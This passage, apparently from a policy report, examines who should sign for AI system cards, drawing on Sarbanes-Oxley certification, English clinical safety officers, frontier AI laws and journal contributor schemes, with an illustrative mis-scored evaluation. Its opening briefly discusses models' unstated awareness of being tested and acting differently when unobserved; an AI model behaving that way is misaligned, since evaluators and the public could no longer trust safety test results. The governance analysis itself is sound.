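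For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic tried to measure the model's unstated awareness of being tested and to suppress the internal activity associated with it. In August, Anthropic still listed as a limitation of its risk assessment that such awareness might be more common than it believed. An evaluator, or a signatory with good reason to trust the evaluator, can vouch for what a model did in a test, but not on that basis alone for what the model will do when it believes nobody is testing it.

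A signatory can still promise to have the question investigated, for instance by comparing test results with transcripts of ordinary use. The investigation may end without an answer. The hydroxychloroquine paper was retracted by its authors when they could not verify their data. For a system card, the equivalent would be to withdraw the claim that depends on the test, or state it with less confidence, and then reconsider any release that relied on that claim.

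## Certification by a responsible officer

American law requires the chief executive of a large listed company to sign for its accounts, under statutory conditions, though nobody expects the executive to have kept them. The certifying officer neither produced the report nor claims to have done so, which makes certification the main alternative to authorship as a way of attaching a named person to a safety claim.

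### What section 302 makes executives state

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, the chief executive and the finance chief must each certify every annual and quarterly report. The text in the U.S. Code (2010) has them state that:

1. they have reviewed the report;
2. "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, meaning one that would matter to an investor, and omits nothing whose absence would make it misleading;
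3. again based on their knowledge, the financial information will "fairly present in all material respects" the company's condition and results;
4. they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that colleagues bring material information to them, have evaluated them within the previous 90 days, and have put their conclusions in the report;
5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about every significant deficiency in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by people with an important role in them; and
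6. they have indicated in the report whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

In the second and third statements, the officer vouches for the content, but only to the best of their knowledge. The fourth concerns how the officer acquired that knowledge. An executive who has never checked an invoice can truthfully make all six statements if the company has a working system for finding bad invoices and reporting them upwards.

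The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, put section 302 into effect that August. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) bars officers from changing the wording of the certificate, even in ways that seem inconsequential. This solves the problem of an unexplained signature, because readers can look up what every signer has claimed, and it stops a cautious lawyer from softening the text.

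The SEC was much less strict about how officers should prepare. It required no particular procedure for evaluating controls and only recommended that companies set up a committee to consider what they must disclose. It estimated that certifying a foreign company's annual report would take another five hours, for "reading and thinking critically". At two minutes a page, reading Anthropic's August risk report once would take more than five hours.

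### How far ignorance protects the signer

Suppose a subsidiary invents sales and hides the fraud from headquarters. If the chief executive certifies the accounts in good faith, the second statement is true even though the accounts are false, because it covers only what the executive knows. On its own, this knowledge qualifier would give executives an incentive to learn as little as possible.

The first and fourth statements limit this because they lack the qualifier. In 2004 the SEC sued over the accounts of Cedric Kushner Promotions, alleging that its chief executive had signed the annual report and the certificate without reading either. *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004) cites a lawyer's view that the SEC would probably have sued anyway because the alleged conduct was so bad. But an officer who has not read the report cannot truthfully certify having reviewed it, whatever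 the officer knew about the figures.

Willie Gault, the chief executive of Heart Tronics, certified a quarterly report in 2008, including the statement about internal controls, and later testified that he "didn't know what internal controls were". He argued on appeal that the report had described the company's finances accurately. The Ninth Circuit judges held in *SEC v. Willie Gault* (2018) that this did not help him, because he had also certified that he was responsible for the controls and had evaluated them. They quoted the statement in an earlier decision, *SEC v. Jensen*, that "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant".

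The certificate was therefore false, whether or not the report was accurate. An executive could make the same mistake with a system card by certifying that the company had checked its evaluations without knowing what the checks were. Readers would then be relying on an assurance the executive had no basis for giving, even if every result in the card was right.

The courts have not fully settled how much an officer must know before a false certificate becomes an offence. Posner (2016) describes *Jensen* as the first appeals court decision to confirm that the SEC can sue over false certificates, not only missing ones. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Permits SEC to Assert Standalone Claim for False Sarbanes-Oxley Certification* reports that one of the three judges, Carlos Bea, wanted to limit such cases to officers who knew the certificate was false or were reckless about it. The majority left the point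 open. In Gault's case, the trial court set the penalty for false certification at the lowest tier, $6,500, because the jury had not needed to make a finding about his state of mind. The court also imposed a $65,000 penalty for knowingly evading internal controls and barred him from running a listed company until he could show that he knew the securities laws.

### Criminal penalties and lost bonuses

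Section 906 of the Act requires a second, shorter statement, in which the two officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The statement has no knowledge qualifier, but the penalties, which are in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, apply only to an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short. That officer faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the officer certifies it willfully, the limits are $5 million and 20 years.

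Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay any bonus and any profit on the company's shares from the 12 months after the false accounts came out. The court in *Jensen* confirmed that this applies even when the misconduct was somebody else's. This gives executives a reason to look for problems that the knowledge qualifier would let them ignore.

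The SEC has used section 302 sparingly. *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020), a law firm's review of five years of enforcement, found that the SEC was reluctant to pursue a false certificate unless there was also fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. An officer who signs carelessly therefore faces little risk of SEC action if the accounts have no serious problems.

The certificate also lacks criterion 4's promise to see later questions resolved. An officer under section 302 makes statements about a report on a particular date, and may be liable for the accounts without having to answer an outsider who doubts one of the figures.

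### Whether certification improved accuracy

The cleanest test of whether a signature affects investors came just before the Act. On June 27, 2002, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings by August 14. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* examined share prices around the date on which each company certified, and around August 15 for those that had not. If investors had learned anything new from the signatures, the first group's shares should have risen and the second group's fallen. Neither group's shares moved noticeably. Bruce Haslem, one of the researchers, said in *FSU researcher* (Yeager, 2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

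*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) studied the same order but found that the shares of certifying companies rose on average by more than the market would explain. The disagreement between the two studies about whether there was any effect suggests that the effect, if real, was small or depended on how the researchers measured it.

Even a clear result would not have settled whether certification makes reports more accurate, because share prices show only what investors believed. The order also covered accounts that the companies had already published, so it could not have made anyone prepare them more carefully. Certification might still have made executives more careful in 2003, even if it had no effect on investors in August 2002.

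*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* comes closer to measuring accuracy. It found that companies that chose to include a certificate before the law required one were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their earnings. But honest executives have more reason to volunteer a signature, so the finding does not show that requiring signatures by law would improve a dishonest company's reporting.

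The evidence on internal controls is more discouraging. Section 404 of the Act requires management to report each year on whether the company's financial controls work, and most larger companies must also get an auditor's opinion. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that had corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Honest and well-informed managers should have reported these weaknesses, but only a minority of the companies had done so while the errors were occurring, and the share fell over time.

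A follow-up study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that filed corrections between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Global Compliance News reports that 134 of them, about 20%, had disclosed material weaknesses beforehand. According to the American Accounting Association, companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalized than those that had not, even where the misstatement seemed intentional. One likely reason is that managers who have reported a weakness can hardly claim later that they were unaware of it.

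Neither study shows how often controls prevented an error, because a company with good controls would seldom have needed to correct its accounts. They do show that when companies have a duty to report weaknesses, those that report candidly can be penalised for it. If a regulator used Anthropic's disclosures about its failed safeguards mainly as evidence against the company, Anthropic's rivals would learn not to disclose their own failures.

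Certification may also protect chief executives. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 applies, which are otherwise much alike. After correcting their accounts, exempt companies were more likely to replace their chief executives than those covered by the section. There was no such difference for finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the figures but less visible. The researchers think that dismissing a chief executive was largely symbolic. If so, companies that had complied with section 404 seem to have had less need to do it, perhaps because outsiders already trusted them more.

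*SOX after Ten Years* (Srinivasan and Coates, 2014), a review of more than 120 papers, cites surveys of informed people suggesting that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act improved financial reporting. The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014) highlights the review's more cautious finding that it is hard to show the Act was beneficial overall. The effect of the officers' signatures is even harder to assess because Section 302, which requires them, took effect for nearly all listed companies at once, alongside a new regulator for auditors and other reforms, so there is no good comparison group. Cunningham (2025) argued in testimony to a committee of Congress that regulators should give officers' certificates more weight than "audit boilerplate". The evidence gives little support for this, since no study cited here isolates a gain in accuracy from the signature alone.

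### Clinical safety officers in England

Unlike Section 302, which assigns sign-off by rank, England's standard for health software, DCB0129, assigns it by qualification. A manufacturer must look for ways its product could harm patients, record them in a hazard log with what it has done about each, and write a safety case, which a clinical safety officer must approve. The officer must be a suitably experienced clinician who has a current professional registration and knows how to manage risk.

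The requirement makes most sense for hazards that look trivial to an engineer. Suppose a prescribing system shows a child's weight in pounds where the nurse expects kilograms. A programmer would see a wrong label, but a paediatrician would see that the error more than doubles every weight-based dose. A chief executive could read that entry in the hazard log without realising it was the most important one.

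Professional registration also gives the officer a reason not to approve a safety case just to please the employer. A doctor or nurse who approves one carelessly can lose the right to practise, and the body that decides this does not answer to the software company. The Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic has no comparable licence, because AI safety has no professional register.

DCB0129 allows the manufacturer to appoint one of its own employees as the officer. Much of the independent scrutiny comes from a companion standard, DCB0160, under which the hospital or other organisation installing the software assesses the risks again with its own clinical safety officer. This second officer works for the organisation whose patients would be harmed and has no product to sell. That is better than an adviser who is independent in name only, such as the one that signed off the Nimrod safety case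 without reading it.

This arrangement would need to change for a frontier developer. One clinician can understand most of the ways a prescribing system might hurt someone, but no single specialist can judge the biology, cybersecurity and alignment chapters of a system card. A developer would therefore need several qualified officers, each approving the part they understood, and someone else to approve the overall conclusion. A large customer could take the hospital's role for its own uses, but it could not test whether a model helps strangers make weapons, and the people at risk from that are not customers.

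### What AI laws require

The laws on frontier AI regulate what companies publish and how they organise themselves. They say much less about who signs.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption partly serves the same purpose as the knowledge qualifier, but it is stricter because an honest belief must also be reasonable.

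California's SB 53 does not require any named person to sign. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from the developer. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law also requires internal governance practices that ensure the developer's framework is carried out, but it does not specify an office responsible for them. OpenAI treats its Safety and Security Model Report as the transparency report that the law requires.

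An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly because he objected to which models it covered.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but it did not require those personnel to certify anything. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The fine again falls on the developer, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the maximum for a first violation at $1 million.

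Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit does not make the chief executive a certifying officer, but it would give an executive who wanted to certify a report a better basis for doing so.

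The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on responsibility. Developers sign the Code voluntarily, as companies, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They then divide responsibility for the most severe risks among four jobs:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company assesses and reduces the risks.
- Executives who run the relevant business, such as the head of research, own the risks and manage them.
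- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work.
- An internal auditor or someone similar gives assurance that the arrangements are adequate.

This division is the Code's model arrangement, and a developer that follows it can presume it has met the commitment. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. Section 302 requires no such separation, and the executives who certify a company's accounts usually have bonuses that depend on those accounts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, goes further for models that can greatly accelerate AI research. It would require both a governance board and an outside organisation to approve the safety case before staff could use such a model.

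Still, the Code does not require any of these people to sign a personal statement that a model report is accurate. Under the AI Act, a company that gives the European Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That maximum is far larger than any of the American fines, and the company pays it, as it does in the American cases.

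Sarbanes-Oxley already applies to some developers. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company, so its chief executive certifies its annual report. The SEC designed the controls supporting that certification to catch material non-financial information too, which would include a safety failure serious enough to affect investors. But the certification does not cover system cards, and a danger to the public may have little effect on the share price until the harm has occurred.

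### A certificate for a system card

A developer could adopt section 302's structure without waiting for a law. The chief executive and a senior person closer to the evidence might both sign, much as Anthropic already has two approvers for its risk reports. They would state that they had read the card and the unresolved objections to it, and that, to their knowledge, it omitted no important unfavourable result. They would also state that the company had procedures for bringing failed safeguards, invalid tests and dissent to their attention, that somebody had tested those procedures in the past 90 days, and that they had told the board about any serious weakness.

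Officers can certify without having run an evaluation themselves. Section 302 in effect requires a "reasonable inquiry", though it does not use those words, because an officer cannot truthfully claim to have evaluated controls without finding out whether they work. The 90-day cycle is also practical for a company that releases models every few weeks, since the same procedures cover all of them.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the contractors working without biological classifiers. The approvers apparently didn't know about this, so they could have safely signed a certificate limited to what they knew. The statement about procedures would have been harder to make, because somebody would have had to check that news of a missing safeguard could reach the top. In this case it couldn't, because the flag that switched off the classifiers had also disabled the recording. A good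 test of the controls would probably have found this, but a poor one would have wrongly concluded that the reporting system worked and that there was nothing to report.

Certification would have helped less with METR's main criticism of the same report, that a survey of 16 staff could not support a conclusion about automated research. The drafters had concluded more than their evidence allowed, but no safeguard had failed and nobody had hidden anything, so an officer could have certified every procedure and still approved the conclusion. Catching that kind of mistake takes a reviewer who can judge the argument, and DCB0129's requirement for a qualified officer is meant to provide one.

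A developer would also have to add a promise that section 302 leaves out, but one sentence would be enough. In it, the officers would promise to have credible challenges to the card investigated and to publish the outcome. They would then meet criterion 4 as well as certifying the card, without needing to be called authors.

### The lack of settled standards and auditors

Financial certification depends on accounting rules and audits. The rules for recording a lease or a sale are detailed, so two competent accountants will usually reach similar figures, and auditors then test those figures. If an executive wrongly certifies that the accounts are fair, other people can show the error. There is no agreed method for deciding whether a model's risk of catastrophe is "low" or "very low", so an executive who certified either rating would risk almost nothing by signing, and the signature would provide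 little assurance.

The financial certificate depends less on settled rules than it seems, which partly answers the objection. The SEC deliberately did not limit "fairly present" to compliance with accepted accounting principles. Officers also certify that the company chose suitable accounting policies and disclosed anything else investors need for an accurate picture, both of which require judgment. But these judgments start from a large body of rules, and the objection is correct that AI developers have nothing similar for an overall rating of risk.

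System cards and safety cases contain many statements that are either true or false. An officer can certify which version of the model the testers used, whether the card includes every evaluation the company planned, how much time outside evaluators had, and which of their objections remain open. Showing that one of these statements is wrong doesn't require an agreed scale of catastrophic risk. Officers should therefore certify the facts and procedures, and present the overall rating as their judgment, with reasons.

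Courts can also decide whether an inquiry was reasonable before an industry has agreed on a standard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs did without one at the time, but the owner was still at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, if checking for a safeguard would have taken an engineer an afternoon, an executive could not excuse its absence by pointing out that other developers don't check for it either. The comparison is limited because the tugboat case concerned an owner's negligence after a loss, and a court might find it much harder to say how many hours of red-teaming are reasonable.

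The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues describe standards for outside assessment as "nascent" and note that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. They propose four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, at which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. The top two are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They also want a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one Sarbanes-Oxley created for accounting firms. Until something like this exists, outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a certificate was prepared carefully.

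Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, when the developer changes the model or the software around it. Annual accounts mostly avoid this problem because they describe a year that is over. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit finding should lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. A certificate could work the same way if it specified the model version and the conditions under which the officers would withdraw it. OpenAI already decides at least every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models. It has also committed to updating those covered by EU law when it has reason to think that the basis for accepting a risk has been materially undermined, but no officer has to sign again when that happens.

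Better standards and more auditors would not solve everything. The companies that Rice, Weber and Wu studied had both, and about four in five still failed to disclose a serious weakness before they had to correct their accounts. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster that found a "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts despite formal compliance. An AI developer's officers would have weaker standards and fewer outside checks, so certification would probably expose careless executives more often than those determined to hide problems.

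## Contributor statements and guarantors

In 1997 Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the journal *JAMA*, and his colleagues Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that journals stop naming authors. Each paper would instead list its contributors and what each had done, and would name one or more guarantors for the integrity of the whole paper.

### The case for replacing authors

Rennie, Yank and Emanuel observed that a byline credits everyone without showing who did what. The longer the byline, the easier it is for each person on it to leave responsibility to the others. The three proposed replacing authors with contributors and guarantors, a radical change that Kiermer and colleagues recall they thought necessary "to buttress accountability".

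*Credit and Recognition for Contributions to Data-Sharing Platforms* summarises the two roles. Contributors had to make a substantial contribution and accept responsibility for it, but did not have to write or revise any of the manuscript. Guarantors also had to contribute substantially, and had to organise, oversee and double-check the work.

An engineer who ran a biology evaluation but never saw a draft of the system card would not qualify as an author under ICMJE's criteria. The 1997 proposal would list that engineer as a contributor and make them responsible for the test. An executive who only approved the card could not be a guarantor under the proposal, even if willing to answer for the work, because a guarantor must have taken part in it.

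ICMJE discussed an early version of the contributorship proposal in July 1996. It declined to redefine authorship in terms of contributions, but added that journals might ask authors to specify theirs. ICMJE now strongly encourages editors to adopt a contributorship policy, but notes that such a policy doesn't settle how much a person must do to count as an author. Almost 30 years after the proposal, Marušić concluded in *Forward to the Past* that contributorship had not replaced authorship.

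Kiermer and colleagues blame this partly on the committees that assess researchers, which have no reliable way to take contributors who aren't authors into account. That obstacle is smaller at an AI company, which decides for itself what its staff get credit for.

### The guarantor at BMJ

BMJ, the publisher of *The BMJ* and other medical journals, kept authors and added contributors and guarantors. BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship* requires every article to include a statement of who did what in planning, conducting and reporting the work. The statement can include people who are not authors, and everyone named in it must give permission. It must also identify a guarantor, who takes full responsibility for the study, the finished article or both. The guarantor must have had access to the data and the final say over publication.

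BMJ's conditions fit an executive better than the 1997 version does. A chief executive can get access to the data and usually controls publication. BMJ's policy also does not explicitly require the guarantor to be an author, although in a clinical paper it would be odd if they were not. But the conditions do not require the guarantor to be competent to judge an answer, and anyone who promises to resolve questions about a system card needs that competence too. BMJ can more safely omit this requirement because its guarantors are normally researchers in the field.

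### What CRediT records

Early contribution statements were free text. *Evolution and adoption of contributor role ontologies and taxonomies* explains that authors described similar tasks in different ways, which made contributions hard to search or add up. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, replaced free text with 14 standard roles. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors*, from the American standards body that hosts the taxonomy, defines them. They fall roughly into four groups:

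- planning the research: conceptualization and methodology;
- doing it: investigation, software, data curation, formal analysis, validation and visualization;
- supporting it: funding acquisition, resources, project administration and supervision;
- writing: the original draft, and review and editing.

CRediT came into general use in 2015, and researchers still use version 1.0. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which about 850,000 of the 2024 papers with available full text, or 22.5%, used CRediT.

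CRediT covers only the first two of the four ICMJE criteria. Several roles correspond to criterion 1, and the two writing roles correspond loosely to criterion 2. No role corresponds to final approval or accountability. The definitions of supervision and project administration contain the word "responsibility", but only for planning and carrying out the research, not for dealing with questions afterwards. NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)* presents information about contributors as a support for accountability. This information does help a critic find the right person, but that person has not promised to do anything.

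CRediT is also too coarse for some of the distinctions that matter in a system card. Hosseini and colleagues' examples of "review and editing" include both commenting on a draft and copy-editing it, so the role can't separate a critical reviewer from a proofreader. *Method Reporting with Initials for Transparency (MeRIT)* cites a survey of 30,770 papers in which 55% of authors claimed "methodology", with an average of seven authors per paper, so a reader with a question about the method would have about four people to ask. MeRIT proposes putting initials beside each task in the methods section. This would work well for a system card, where a reader wants to know who scored a particular test rather than who did "formal analysis" in a 200-page document.

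### How accurate the statements are

Contribution statements are self-reports and can be inaccurate, since the answers depend on the type of form. *Quantification of Authors' Contributions and Eligibility for Authorship* describes a randomised trial in which 64.7% of authors failed the ICMJE criteria when they answered yes-or-no questions about their contributions, but only 13.8% failed when they rated their contributions on a scale. *Author contributions to ecological publications* cites similar results from the *Croatian Medical Journal*, where the share of authors who appeared to be honorary was 19%, 55% or 63%, depending on the form.

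People also contradict themselves. Editors of the same Croatian journal had 201 corresponding authors fill in one form twice, a few weeks apart, and about 70% changed at least one answer about their own contribution. Only 4% changed their answer about whether they had helped to design the study, but 21% changed it about whether they were willing to guarantee the integrity of the whole study. People remember helping to design a study, but a guarantee given by ticking a box is apparently easy to forget, or was never a firm commitment. A developer that wants a guarantor should therefore have that person sign a specific promise.

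Maddi and Teixeira da Silva (2024), in *Beyond Authorship*, looked for undeserved authorship in the declared roles of 81,823 *PLOS ONE* articles. In 9.14% of them, at least one author had declared only supporting roles, such as funding or supervision, which do not justify authorship. This figure is probably too low, because the roles are self-reported and an undeserving author could have avoided being counted by also claiming "review and editing".

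The evidence about claims to have written part of a paper is more encouraging. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, identified writers by the personal shorthand commands in the source files of scientific papers. When this method identified someone as a writer, the published statement also listed them as one 88% of the time. The method identified only 69% of the people who claimed to have written something, but the other claims could still be true because not everyone uses personal commands. Yang and colleagues were using the statements to test their method, not checking the statements themselves, but this much agreement would be unlikely if the statements were mostly invented.

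Journals can make contributor statements more reliable by asking each person separately. *Simple Rules for Editors* (Patterson and Cohen, 2007) explains that *PLoS Medicine* e-mailed every author to confirm their contribution and made no final decision until all had replied. A developer could do the same and would have better evidence than a journal, because the version histories of its code and drafts show who changed what.

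### An invented system card

No developer discussed here uses all of the following scheme. Suppose a company publishes a 200-page system card for a new model, with eight chapters of evaluations. The card names 70 people, and each signs a short statement with fixed wording.

| Role | People | Signed statement | What the person takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section contributors | 60 | "I did the tasks marked with my initials." | Their own tasks |
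| Evaluation leads, one per chapter | 8 | "I checked a random sample of scores against the transcripts, and I believe this chapter's results are correct." | Vouching for one set of evaluations |
| Guarantor | 1 | "I will have any credible question about this card investigated, and will publish the outcome." | Answerability for the whole card |
| Release officer | 1 | "I have read this card and the dissent, and I approve the release of this version of the model." | Sign-off on the release |

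The journal *Nature* proposed that at least one author from each collaborating group sign a statement, which is a precedent for sign-off by evaluation leads. Martin Fenner wrote on a blog that he thought this would help against honorary authorship but would be hard to enforce in large projects. A single company can enforce it more easily because it can hold back a chapter until the chapter's lead has signed.

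The guarantor in this example is a senior safety researcher who helped design several of the tests and reviewed the full draft. This person would meet the 1997 definition and might meet all four ICMJE criteria. The guarantor can open any record, order a test repeated and publish a correction without the release officer's consent. If publishing a correction required that consent, an officer who did not want to reopen the release could block it. If the guarantor leaves the company, the company updates the card with a successor's name.

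One of the biology contributors adds a note of dissent, pointing out that the new model is better than its predecessor at nearly everything else but scored 58% on a virology test on which the predecessor scored 66%. The contributor wants someone to check the scoring before release. The guarantor replies in print that the new model probably refuses more of these questions.

Developers already do several parts of this. OpenAI has listed the contributors to a card, but not their tasks, and METR signs off on its own summaries much as an evaluation lead would. Anthropic has two executives approve its risk reports and publishes critical reviews of them. The short list of authors and reviewers on Anthropic's 2025 pilot report is the closest thing to a guarantor. A named guarantor for a whole system card, and signed dissent by an employee within it, would be new among the documents considered here.

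### Tracing a mis-scored test

Three weeks after the release, an outside researcher repeats the virology test and gets 73%. The company's scoring program had accepted only bare letters as answers, and the new model often put the letter in brackets. Of the 200 answers, the program had counted 116 (58%) as correct and rejected another 30 correct ones. The error matters because the company's policy calls for further testing of any model that scores above 70%.

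| Question | Corporate byline | List of 500 names | Illustrative scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the researcher write to? | The company's general contact address | Any of several dozen people credited with safety work | The guarantor and the biology lead |
| Who vouched for the 58%? | The company, as "we" | Nobody in particular | The biology lead |
| Who has promised to have it investigated? | No identified person | No identified person | The guarantor |
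| Who answers for the release? | The company | The company | The release officer, by name |

A company that publishes a card under a corporate byline may still correct it quickly, as Anthropic did with its Mythos Preview card. But if nobody replies, the researcher can't tell whether the message reached anyone who understood it.

The list of 500 gives the researcher more people to contact, and one of them may well be the engineer who wrote the scoring program. The engineer could confirm the mistake within the hour but might have no authority to change the card. Others on the list could reasonably assume that somebody else was handling the problem.

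Under the scheme, four people are responsible for different things. The engineer made an ordinary programming mistake and has to help fix it. The biology lead vouched for a wrong figure, and whether that was negligent depends on how they checked it. A random sample of 20 answers would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 30 that the program wrongly rejected. If the lead kept a record of a sample that size, they were unlucky or overlooked something, but if there was no sample, the statement they signed was false.

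The release officer approved the model in good faith based on a wrong number, but now knows that the model needed further testing. The officer would be at fault for leaving it on the market without reconsidering.

The guarantor is in the most awkward position because they must have the test rescored and the card corrected after dismissing the dissent that would have caught the error. An inquiry into how the error happened would partly be about their own conduct, so they should hand it to somebody else, such as a board member. The scheme does not prevent this conflict, but the printed note lets readers see it. With a corporate byline, nobody outside the company would know that an employee had raised the problem before release.

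### Objections to naming individuals

Some of the people named would be at risk. Anyone who tests models for help with biological weapons could attract threats from the public, and a list of staff with access to dangerous material or model weights would be useful to a spy or a thief. One reply is that the scheme does not depend on all 70 names. The guarantor and the release officer are senior people whose positions are often public already. Section contributors could be listed only if they agree, as at BMJ, and the company could leave out anyone whose work is especially sensitive. This would deal with most of the risk to junior staff, but not the risk to the eight evaluation leads, who do sensitive work and whose names readers have good reason to want.

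Naming people may also expose junior employees to blame for their superiors' decisions. Suppose the release officer had given the biology team two days to do a week's work. The lead's name would be beside the wrong figure, and the company could dismiss the lead and take no further action. Academics have much less at stake, but even they are nervous about recording who did what. In *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026) surveyed 21 computing researchers and left their quotations unlabelled, partly because some worried greatly about anonymity. The paper warns that contribution statements can cause conflict within a team, and recommends that publishers offer templates but not require the statements.

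Solen and colleagues also found that the statements matter particularly to younger researchers and others who might otherwise face bias. They matter to junior employees at a company too, because under a corporate byline a junior employee can be blamed in private, with no public record of who set the deadline. The scheme protects leads better if the card states how long each team had, and if leads can refuse to sign or sign with a reservation. It would fail if leads who refused lost their jobs. A company that cannot credibly promise that they will keep their jobs should not ask junior staff to be leads.

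People who expect to be blamed will write defensively. They may qualify every finding until it means little, or leave out an odd result that they can't explain. Fixed wording, like that of the certificates American executives sign for company accounts, stops people from weakening the statements they sign, but not the chapters themselves. Evidence from those accounts supports this concern, since companies that had admitted to weak controls were more likely to be penalised when errors came to light. A developer could reduce the pressure by promising not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly. Some defensive writing would probably remain, which is a drawback of the scheme.

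The most principled objection is that the company alone should answer. It earns the money, sets the schedule and can pay compensation, and naming individuals lets it shift blame to them. This is convincing about liability, since an engineer should not have to pay for harm caused by a product that executives chose to release, but nothing in the scheme requires that. The objection is less convincing about answerability. A company can reply to the researcher only if an employee reads the message and has the test rescored, and the scheme would let outsiders know who that employee is. ICMJE's rule that a group must identify its responsible members reflects a similar view.

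### Naming roles in public and people to a regulator

A developer could meet some of these objections by publishing roles and giving the names to a regulator. The card would list the biology lead as having checked the scores and give a contact address for that role, while the regulator would keep a dated list of who held each role. An inquiry could then interview the right person even if the company had since reorganised. The regulator could also check whether the biology lead was qualified, and whether the company had asked one person to vouch for five chapters in one week.

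Readers would be unable to see for themselves that a lead had a relevant conflict of interest, or that three leads had resigned since the last card. The arrangement also needs a regulator that will accept and review such a list. The AI laws in California, New York and the EU do not clearly provide for one, so in the meantime a developer might file the list with an outside auditor.

A reasonable compromise would be to always publish the names of the guarantor and the release officer. Evaluation leads would be named unless they had a safety reason to stay anonymous, in which case their names would go to the regulator or auditor. Contributors could choose whether to be named. In the example, the researcher would still know whom to write to about the virology score, even if the biology lead's name were confidential.
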